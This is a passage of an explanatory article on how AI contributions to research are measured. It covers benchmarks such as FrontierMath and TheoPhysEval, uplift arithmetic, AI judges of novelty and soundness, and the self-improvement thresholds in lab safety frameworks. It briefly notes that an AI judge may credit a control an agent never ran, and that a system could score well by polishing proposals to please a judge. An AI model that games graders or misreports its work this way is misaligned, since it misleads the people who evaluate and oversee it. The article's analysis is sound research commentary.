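# Testing AI's contribution to research: discovery tasks, economic measures and their validity

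## What a test of research contribution measures

A test of research contribution measures whether an AI system can add something to a field that its researchers did not already have. Most AI tests are scored by comparing the system's responses with known answers. An open research question has no known answer, so a tester needs another way to tell a good result from a bad one.

*Research contribution* here means a result that is new, correct and useful to others working on the question. A result can easily meet some of these conditions but not others. The sum of two random forty-digit numbers is almost certainly new and easy to get right, but it isn't useful. A theorem that someone proves again, having missed a paper from 1974, is correct but not new. OpenAI grades some of these qualities separately in EUREKA-Bench, an internal test described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*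 (Turner, 2026). The system has to devise new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as predicting protein stability. It gets one grade for how accurately the method predicts results it has not seen, and another for novelty. Neither grade measures whether working biologists would adopt the method, which can take years to find out.

### One project, stage by stage

In Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), eight AI researchers described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. For research in general, it helps to treat choosing a problem as a separate stage and to add convincing others as the last one, since a result that nobody believes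 is of little use. An invented project illustrates all six stages.

A laboratory has a small model that names bird species from sound recordings. It does well on stored recordings, but in the field it mislabels 40% of the birds when it rains. A researcher decides to spend two months on this failure rather than on any of a dozen other problems (choosing a problem). The researcher suspects that the model has been relying on the background hum of each recording site, which indicates which birds live there, and that rain drowns out the hum (forming an idea). To test this, the researcher plans to retrain one copy of the model on recordings with the backgrounds swapped between sites and, as a control, another copy on recordings with the same amount of random noise added (designing experiments). The researcher then writes the code, fixes the bugs and runs each kind of training several times (carrying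 them out). Errors in the rain fall to 25% with swapped backgrounds and to 30% with random noise. Noise of any kind could therefore account for ten of the fifteen points of improvement, and only the other five support the researcher's explanation (interpreting results). The researcher writes this up, publishes the code, answers a reviewer who blames the microphones, and waits to see whether groups studying other birds find the same (convincing others).

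Testers could build very different tests out of this one project.

| Kind of test | What the system would receive | What it would have to produce | Stages the test covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of ideas | The failure in the rain | A written proposal for specialists to score | Forming an idea; designing experiments, on paper only |
| Unsolved problem | An accuracy in the rain that nobody has reached | A model that reaches it | The end result alone |
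| Replication | The published paper, with or without its code | The same error rates | Mostly carrying out |
| Rediscovery | The recordings and the model, without the paper | The explanation from background hum | Forming an idea through to interpreting |
| Simulated world | An artificial forest whose rules the testers wrote | Experiments, and an explanation that fits the rules | Designing and interpreting |
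| Complete project | A broad topic, such as bird recognition | A finished paper for specialists to grade | All six, though the testers narrow the choice of problem |
| Computing time saved | Training code and a target accuracy | A way to reach the target with less computing | Designing and interpreting, with some carrying out |
| Research assistance | Whatever the researcher hands over | Help, whose effect shows when testers compare researchers with and without it | Depends on what the researcher hands over |

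Tests cover choosing a problem least, because in nearly every row the testers have already chosen it. They cover carrying out experiments most, partly for convenience and partly because that stage takes so much of researchers' time. All eight of Owen's interviewees stressed how long engineering and debugging take. Six stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, which they said go quickly. A test that weights the stages by working hours will therefore measure mostly execution, even if a project's success depends on a few hours' thought at the beginning. The interviews date from August 2024, and the division of hours has probably changed since then. Chan and colleagues expect that greater use of AI could shift people towards checking whether experiments are sound.

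The stages also depend on one another, which the table does not show. One interviewee imagined asking an agent to try a method from a paper and being told that it had failed. The interviewee would not know whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. Similarly, if a bug in the bird project had left the backgrounds unswapped, the result would have looked like evidence against the idea. A test that scores each stage separately can miss errors in interpretation caused by poor execution.

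### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose that testers collect fifty published papers like the one on birds and give a system one point for each paper whose main numbers it reproduces. This is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. The system tested is usually an *agent*, an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a code interpreter or a browser. Here it reads the paper, writes the training code, runs it and fixes what breaks. The model runs within a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness might let the model open files and save notes between training runs, and might stop it after 24 hours. The score depends on both the model and the harness. The same model might reproduce far fewer papers with a two-hour limit, and Chan and colleagues warn that such differences in setup make it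 hard to compare results across laboratories.

Counting reproduced numbers is a crude measure, so testers may prefer a *rubric*, a written list of conditions for grading a piece of work. For example, a rubric might award two points if the control recordings are as noisy as the swapped ones. Hiring specialists to grade fifty projects this way is expensive, so testers often use an *AI judge*, a language model that grades another system's output. An AI judge is cheap and quick, but it may award the two points to a write-up that describes a control the agent never ran.

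A test's *construct* is the ability it is meant to measure. Nobody can observe a construct directly. In the replication benchmark, it is something like skill in carrying out experiments, and the score is only a sign of that skill. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated runs or different graders give the same score. An agent that reproduces 31, 30 and 32 papers on three attempts has a reliable score, unlike one that reproduces 12, 45 and 30. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from the score. Validity is a property of the conclusion, so the same score can support a modest conclusion but not an ambitious one. Reproducing 31 papers out of 50 is decent evidence that a system can carry out an experiment somebody else has described, but hardly any evidence that it would have thought of the experiment, however reliable the score.

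Another problem that arises over time is *contamination*, a model's exposure to a test's answers before or during the test. If the code for the bird paper was online when developers gathered the model's training data, the model may recall the code instead of working it out. Other tests carry the same risk. Chan and colleagues note that some tests of AI research draw their tasks from public code, competition sites and published papers. One defence is to use unpublished results. For its Bio-Probe test, which Turner also describes, OpenAI collected 21 private experimental results from seven academics, and the model has to estimate the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. Relying on private results keeps the sample small, so a few lucky estimates can change the score.

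A test is *saturated* when systems score so near the maximum that it no longer shows which one is better, or by how much. It still shows that they can do the tasks. Chan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, which had saturated all of the company's cybersecurity evaluations.

### Three claims about AI and research

People who cite test results often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

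The task claim is that a system can do some piece of research work, such as reproducing the bird experiment. A benchmark can support this claim directly, at least for tasks like those it contains.

The discovery claim is that a system can make a research contribution unaided. To test it, evaluators have to check that the result is new, correct and useful, and also account for the human share in it, including who chose the problem, how many attempts the system made and who picked out the good one. If a system writes a thousand conjectures and a mathematician finds the one that is both true and interesting, they made the discovery together, and the mathematician may have done the harder part.

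The acceleration claim is that using AI speeds up real-world research. This can be true even if AI makes no discoveries and only writes the code. AI can also make discoveries in a field without speeding it up, if the discoveries are few or if checking them takes as much time as they save.

Simple arithmetic shows how loosely the task claim and the acceleration claim hang together. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes into tasks AI can do, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes those tasks. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

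1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A perfect score on the same test can mean very different speedups for different researchers. Owen showed interviewees a sample task in which an agent has to replace one component of a language model with a more efficient variant, retrain the model and measure the effect. One interviewee thought that a system able to do this would automate 60% of their working time, which would make their projects at most 2.5 times as fast, even if the system worked instantly. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Saving three days on a sixty-day project would make it about 5% faster.

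The formula omits some effects. Researchers may spend new hours reviewing the AI's work, which lowers the gain. They may also run easy experiments that they would never have bothered with before, which makes the work more valuable without shortening it. So the acceleration claim needs its own measurements, for instance a comparison of people working with and without AI. *Uplift* is the difference that access to AI makes to what people achieve.

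Even a large uplift for individual researchers does not show how fast the field will advance. Projects also have to wait for computing power or laboratory space, so researchers who work faster may only start waiting sooner.

### Who needs the answer

Forecasters of AI progress care about research on AI itself because of a possible feedback loop in which AI improves the methods for building AI, and the better AI improves them again. Developers are openly pursuing this. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, places building an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's main goals. Forecasters need a numerical estimate of how much AI accelerates research, but benchmarks mostly show which research tasks AI can do. Chan and colleagues judge that benchmarks can show that the automation of AI research is getting closer, but not how far away it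 is. They therefore propose 14 measures to read together, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to computing. A falling headcount at a laboratory might reflect automation or a bad year, but it is stronger evidence of automation if computing's share of spending is also rising.

A science funder with a fixed budget can pay for another postdoctoral researcher, computing, or access to AI, and wants to know which will produce the most useful results in its field. A discovery made by AI in mathematics is poor guidance for a funder of field ecology, where the slowest step may be waiting for the right season to collect data. It would help to measure uplift per unit of money on the kind of project the funder supports.

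For the AI laboratories themselves, the answer can trigger obligations. Several have published safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets thresholds of capability and the precautions that go with them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, has a threshold for automated research in fields where sudden progress could upset international security. For now the company assesses this only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and likely to suit current systems. Either of two findings would meet the threshold:

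- Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

Full substitution is a task claim covering every task the staff do, including choosing problems. No existing kind of benchmark comes near that breadth. Doubled progress is an acceleration claim. Anthropic's definition requires the new pace to be double both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing and better methods together normally multiply effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled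 year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

In its change log, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could have taken an earlier wording of the doubling to refer to researchers' productivity, and that version 3.1, in April, made clear that it refers to AI capabilities. The difference matters for testing because an uplift study can measure productivity in a few weeks, whereas the pace of progress takes several model releases to establish. The cause of any change in pace is a further question. The baseline, which is the last period without AI's help, also gets older as AI contributes more to each new model.

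Anthropic has already reached the limits of testing by task. Until February 2026, its policy had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. That month the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk it tracks, including AI self-improvement. A model at High may not be deployed until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, the company requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considered the framework, most of it from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it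 was now building. The two levels were still in use three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, includes evaluations for High self-improvement. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Astra met that threshold and Sol did not, which made Astra the first model at that level that OpenAI has deployed outside the company.

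A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the framework's Critical level refers to a "superhuman research-scientist" without a criterion for telling such a system from today's, which already exceed people at some narrow tasks. It also objects that OpenAI grades itself. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, outside organisations had tested for biological and cyber risks, but self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. The first objection is more basic, because an outside evaluator would need a criterion too.

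## Why current benchmarks reveal little about new ideas

Most science benchmarks are exams with answers that the testers worked out beforehand. Critics doubt that a high score is much evidence that a model can come up with new ideas. They object that someone else chose the question, the testers already know the answer, only one answer counts as correct, the model may have seen the question before, and the task ends before a researcher would have had to change course. Some of these objections are stronger than others. There is also a serious argument for exams: models that did well on them went on to solve open problems.

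### How fast the exams wear out

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems. Its hardest part is Tier 4. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model can reason and run code, then must submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, for which it gets either one point or none.

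The best model scored 6.3% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Epoch AI later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September 2026, when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra*, the top score was 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. By the end of that month, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% in a run by Epoch AI, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

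Corrections to the benchmark probably explain some of this rise. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others, so a system that solved every problem correctly might have scored well below 100% on the old version. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 83.0% on the corrected version, so the last fifteen points or so are a real improvement.

Models may saturate an exam quickly because they have become good at mathematics, so rapid saturation doesn't prove that the exam measured the wrong thing. But a saturated exam can hide large differences between models. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test written by specialists, OpenAI reports 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 93.7% for Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench Science, where agents carry out scientific workflows, the same two models score 64.6% and 30.0%.

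### Someone else chose the question

The researcher in the bird project picked the failure in the rain from a dozen possible problems. In an exam, the problems are already chosen, and a system can be close to perfect at solving them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. The five AI agents tested could search the literature and run code, and had to give checkable answers, mostly numbers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest agent got 21.

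Some of these problems specify the method as well as the goal. In one, the agent must find the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, of a particular black string by comparing two kinds of minimal surface. The person who wrote the problem had already done much of the thinking. Chandra and colleagues place such calculations late in the scientific process, after physicists have built a theory, found a worthwhile question to ask of it and turned the question into something they can calculate. They also report that, in their experience, agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that people would consider uninteresting, though they have no numbers for this.

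A research question can reveal part of the answer even if it leaves the method open. In *ProjectionBench*, Lew, Cao and Buehler (2026) asked models to predict the findings of 45 recent materials science papers. Given only the topic and the research question, GPT-5.4 achieved an F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 means full agreement with the paper and both missing findings and wrong predictions lower the score. But GPT-5 wrote the research questions after extracting each paper's hypothesis and experimental procedure, so they are likely to point towards the variables that turned out to matter. Lew and colleagues similarly argue that when a test supplies a dataset, the choice of what data to collect, and how, already reflects assumptions about the outcome.

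This objection applies to every exam and limits what a good score can show. It doesn't establish that AI systems choose questions badly, and the evidence for that here is only anecdotal.

### The testers already know the answer

*OpenProblemBench* (2026), a benchmark of unresolved problems, classifies FrontierMath as a test of prerequisites for research because the expected result is already available when the testers build the task. But a result known to the person who set the question might still be new to everyone else. The answers in TheoPhysEval were new in this sense, and some were publishable.

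When a problem's answer is known, a method for reaching it is usually known too. Most contributors to TheoPhysEval took a problem they had solved in a recent paper and changed some of its parameters. The published black string calculation, for example, was in five dimensions, and the test version was in four. The agent had to adapt the equations, handle the points where they diverge and solve the rest numerically. The same task took a co-author of the original paper about a day. Chandra and colleagues call such problems "turn-the-crank" research and say that solving them takes no great originality.

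Somebody working on an open problem doesn't know whether it can be solved. Judging that is a separate skill, and exams hardly test it. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. Testers could measure this skill by mixing unsolvable problems with solvable ones and scoring how well a system tells them apart.

An answer key also limits how good a system can appear to be. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked, they found that the model was right in each case and their own solutions contained errors. FrontierMath had the same problem on a larger scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the June update addressed errors in 42%. As systems overtake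 the people who write the answers, an exam increasingly measures agreement with those people, and a new idea that contradicts the key is marked wrong until someone checks the key.

### Only one answer earns the mark

Multiple-choice questions show this difficulty clearly because they include the right answer. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compares multiple-choice and open-ended questions on the same set of discovery skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 69.5% on the multiple-choice questions and 56.9% on the open-ended ones, while Kimi K2.5 averaged 57.0% and 50.3%. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the gap.

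*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a rebuilt version of LAB-Bench, an earlier benchmark of practical biology research tasks, and has more than 1,900 tasks. The old version might show the model a figure and offer several answers. In the hardest form of the new one, the model gets only the question and has to find the right paper and figure, then answer in its own words. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the kind of task. Many of the questions are new, so harder material may explain part of the drop. Although the new tasks are closer to daily laboratory work, the answers are mostly facts that somebody has already published.

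In December 2025, OpenAI released FrontierScience, an attempt at a more open format. It has two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Former olympiad medallists and national coaches wrote one set, which has short answers. Working scientists wrote the other, a set of research subproblems that a doctoral researcher might meet and would need at least three to five hours to solve. Each research question has a ten-point rubric that gives credit for intermediate steps. An AI judge awards the points, and seven or more count as a success. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, solved 77.1% of the olympiad questions and 25% of the research questions.

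The two sets are also marked differently, so that gap may not reflect only the distance between exams and research. A research answer that earns six and a half points counts as a complete failure. The writers discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's own models did well on, and nobody measured how human specialists would score. Wang and colleagues say that the questions test the reasoning needed to complete a set task more than the ability to come up with ideas. The rubrics also favour an expected answer. One sample question asks how chemists can modify phthalocyanines, a family of dyes, and a point depends on describing one particular process that uses thiolates, so a system that proposed another workable route could lose the point.

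Later scores on the research set are modestly higher. Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* lists 33.4% for Seed-2.0-Pro in May 2026, and LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark. The May figure predates GPT-6 Astra by four months, and FrontierMath results suggest that scores can rise a lot in that time.

Automatic marking can accept more than one answer. In some LABBench2 tasks, the system designs primers, the short pieces of DNA that start the copying of a longer one, and a program tests them by simulating the reaction. Any working design passes, including one that Laurent and colleagues never thought of. So the objection applies much less to tests that check whether a proposal works than to answer keys.

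### The model may have seen the answer

Leaked answers are a poor explanation for the rise in FrontierMath scores. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20. On the easier tiers it did better on the problems OpenAI had access to, solving 52% against 42%. Epoch AI treats neither gap as statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1, made by a company without that access, later scored 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4.

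Without web access, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both with and without access. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, and the prompts usually didn't include those formulas. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. They also can't rule out leaks, since some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions.

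Knowing the literature is a legitimate research skill that people spend years acquiring, but it makes solving a hard problem weaker evidence of originality. A problem may be hard for people mainly because few of them know both the relevant theory and the numerical methods. A system that has learned both can solve it by carefully adapting what is already known.

### The task ends too early

When a problem proves too hard, a researcher can look for a simpler one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues, again drawing on experience, find current agents poor at this. Exam questions don't reward switching problems, because a system that abandons the question loses the mark.

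Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, directly compared models' performance on exams with their performance on longer work. For their Scientific Discovery Evaluation, specialists broke real research projects down into 43 recurring scenarios, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. The evaluation has 1,125 questions on these scenarios. It also has eight projects in which a model proposes candidates, a simulator or other program returns results, and the model revises its proposals over many rounds.

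On the questions, the best score in each field ranged from 0.60 in chemistry and physics to 0.75 in materials science, while GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. The field averages hid large differences between tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning the synthesis of a molecule but 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data.

Models' scores on the questions did not always match their results on the projects. No model did well on questions about transition metal complexes, in which a metal atom is bound to surrounding molecules. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the most polarisable complex among 1.37 million within 100 suggestions. In retrosynthesis, where a chemist works backwards from a target molecule to its ingredients, the leading models did well on the questions but often proposed invalid routes. The best model in that project was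 GPT-4o, an older model without built-in step-by-step reasoning. In other areas, such as gene editing and protein design, good question scores did go with good project results.

Eight projects and one search method are a small basis for a general rule. People also fixed the goal and the range of candidates, so no model had to decide whether polarisability was the right thing to pursue. The models date from 2025, and Song and colleagues saw signs of a plateau, with GPT-5 only slightly ahead of its predecessor o3 and gaining little from extra reasoning. The physics results of October 2026 make a general plateau in scientific problem-solving hard to believe. The mismatch between results on questions and results on projects may have persisted, however. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 out of 50 in TheoPhysEval but passed only 27.4% of attempts in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research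 from start to finish.

### The case for exams

OpenAI argued when it introduced GPT-5.2 that success in mathematics reflected "broad, transferable reasoning skills" that would matter across science. Later events gave the argument some support. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. This suggests that FrontierMath scores gave some indication of the model's ability to contribute to new mathematics.

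Mathematics is an unusual case because mathematicians have already stated thousands of open problems precisely, and proofs can be checked. An open conjecture is much like an exam question that nobody has answered yet, so the step from solving exam questions to proving conjectures may be short. In theoretical physics, where stating the question is a larger part of the work, Chandra and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that autonomous agents had yet to achieve a notable breakthrough, despite their near-perfect calculations. This suggests that exam scores predict discovery where somebody has already posed the question and others can check the answer.

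This evidence is only suggestive, because many things improved at once. Developers with high-scoring models also have more computing power and make more attempts at open problems. A better test would give models released at about the same time the same harness, budget and list of open problems. If exams measure something that matters for discovery, scores recorded beforehand should predict which models solve more. The models' scores on the exam would still have to differ, which rules out Tier 4.

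A developer could get even stronger evidence by training one copy of a model further on exam-style problems and testing whether it then solves more open problems than the original. If only its exam scores rise, the gain came from skill at exams.

Neither comparison tests how well a system chooses questions. To test this, researchers could give each system a field instead of a problem, then have specialists judge its questions and results without knowing which system produced them. The critics expect exam scores to predict little about these judgments, even if the scores predict success on problems that people have already stated. Theoretical physics could provide evidence sooner. If agents start to produce notable results there while still choosing problems poorly, then choosing problems was less of an obstacle than Chandra and colleagues think.

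## Judging research ideas on paper

The cheapest way to find out whether an AI system has good research ideas is to have specialists score its written proposals. Because no answer key limits what the system can suggest, this test avoids several of the objections to exams. But a reviewer who gives a proposal eight out of ten for effectiveness is predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

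### Scores before and after the work

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared AI and human research ideas in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the more than 100 researchers who took part, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, with some doing both. According to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received one of seven topics, such as bias or factuality, and ten related papers. Each proposal had to include a problem statement, a motivation, a step-by-step plan and a backup plan. The reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, and human ideas averaged 4.84. Taken alone, these scores suggest that a 2024 model produced more original ideas than specialists in the field.

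In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out some of the ideas. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from them; 19 got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. The work took 103 hours on average. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

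| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

AI ideas began significantly ahead of human ideas on all four scores and ended behind on all four. Their scores fell further than those of the human ideas, and this difference was statistically significant on every score. It is the most reliable result because each idea is compared with its own earlier rating. Reviewers who read only the proposals had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, so anyone who used those ratings to decide which ideas to fund would have expected an advantage that the final scores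 did not show.

Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average mark. People working on AI ideas spent 19 hours less on average, but they knew their topics slightly better.

The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores doesn't show that they were worse than the human ideas. When each idea counts once, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant. Most become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The second group of reviewers was also judging finished papers, probably by a stricter standard, so the size of the fall doesn't measure how much worse the ideas turned out than the first group had hoped. The overall score of the human ideas fell too, although their other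 scores hardly changed.

The reviewers' comments help to explain the fall. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which they had rarely mentioned before. Some AI proposals had gained from promising work that would take a lot of time or money. One reviewer praised a plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers, but the researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, while no human idea did. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

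The ideas were all for new techniques for prompting language models, and the AI ideas all came from one old model. The study is therefore poor evidence about the ideas of current models. Its evidence about reviewers is less likely to become outdated, because if specialists can't tell from a proposal how a project will turn out, a better model won't change that. Scores before and after execution correlated only weakly in most cases, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

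Running such studies routinely would be expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, which comes to roughly $114,000 for the 43 projects, excluding computing and reviews. Testers who want to compare many models on thousands of ideas therefore usually use AI judges.

### AI judges of novelty and soundness

An AI judge of novelty reads an idea, sometimes along with related papers, and decides whether it is new, or which of two ideas is newer. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, tested such judges in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), using public reviews from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, to form two groups of ideas. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, the more novel group held 154 ideas from highly rated papers whose reviewers had praised their originality, with none disputing it. The less novel group held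 145 ideas from low-rated, rejected papers whose reviewers had questioned their originality. A second comparison paired each of the 154 novel ideas with one that a language model had produced when told only to propose something novel in the same area.

The six judges, all GPT-5 or Claude 4 models, gave unstable verdicts. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift a judge's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Some changes to the set-up, such as telling the judge that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel, reversed its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Letting the judge search the literature or reason for longer helped little, and two systems built to judge novelty did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt.

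The labels in the second comparison are weak, since Ai2 assumed that the generated ideas were less novel. An expert who checked 30 of the pairs agreed with every label, though most of these were pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong. The instability doesn't depend on the labels, because a judge that gives opposite verdicts on the same two ideas must be wrong once, whichever idea is more novel. Testers also can't fix the problem by choosing a judge that is steady on human ideas. Of two judges, the one that was steadier on human ideas became far less steady on generated ones.

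Soundness should be easier to judge than novelty, because a reader can often find a flaw in an experiment without knowing the whole literature. For example, if the bird researcher had not planned a control with random noise, a careful reader could have seen from the proposal alone that the results would be ambiguous. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals extracted from ICLR papers, with the results removed. It labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the soundness scores the paper had received from ICLR reviewers, and excluded papers with middling scores or much disagreement between reviewers.

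With an ordinary prompt, the models on average approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. This screening only slightly reduced the share of unsound proposals, from about 42% of all proposals to 37% of those an average model approved. A stricter prompt, which instructed models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, lowered average approvals to 20% of the unsound proposals and 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal with the stricter one. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best with the stricter prompt, rejecting 72% of the unsound proposals and approving 66% of the sound ones.

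The conference reviewers had seen complete papers, so some low scores may reflect faults in the results that could not be seen in a proposal. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, but a few unusual judgments are unlikely to explain such a high rate.

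A judge that reads only text may also prefer an idea that merely sounds better. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) paired each of 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with a rewrite that nobody had tested. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten of the pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. A system trained to score well with such a judge could do so by polishing the wording of its proposals.

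### Agreement with experienced researchers

Deciding which of two proposals is worth months of work takes *research taste* as well as the ability to spot flaws. Research taste usually means skill in choosing problems and experiments and in drawing conclusions from results. No record exists of what would have happened if researchers had pursued the other proposal, so one solution is to score a model by how often it agrees with experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, does this for AI safety research.

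Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals answering the same question, other researchers shared the preference 53% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident.

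For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated human accuracy by drawing scores at random from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. These scores were higher for the first researcher's preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though among the strongest models on other tests, were near chance.

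With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, because the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 percentage points. Baig and colleagues place Fable 5 only narrowly above chance and every other model they tested within two standard deviations of chance. Small differences among these scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

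The models failed partly because they misread the task. The written instructions told both human raters and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models still did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals came from the same question. On the 74 pairs from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, not far below the human estimate. The models' judgments also depended on something unrelated to research taste, since swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

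The human standard has limits too. Researchers scored fifteen proposals in 90 minutes and discussed them for another hour, a total of ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models, which had no web search, had the means to form a considered opinion. The low agreement before discussion supports this. The benchmark also keeps only the clearest preferences, so a model that matched people on it might still not help with close decisions, where researchers themselves disagree.

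### Forecasts that an experiment can check

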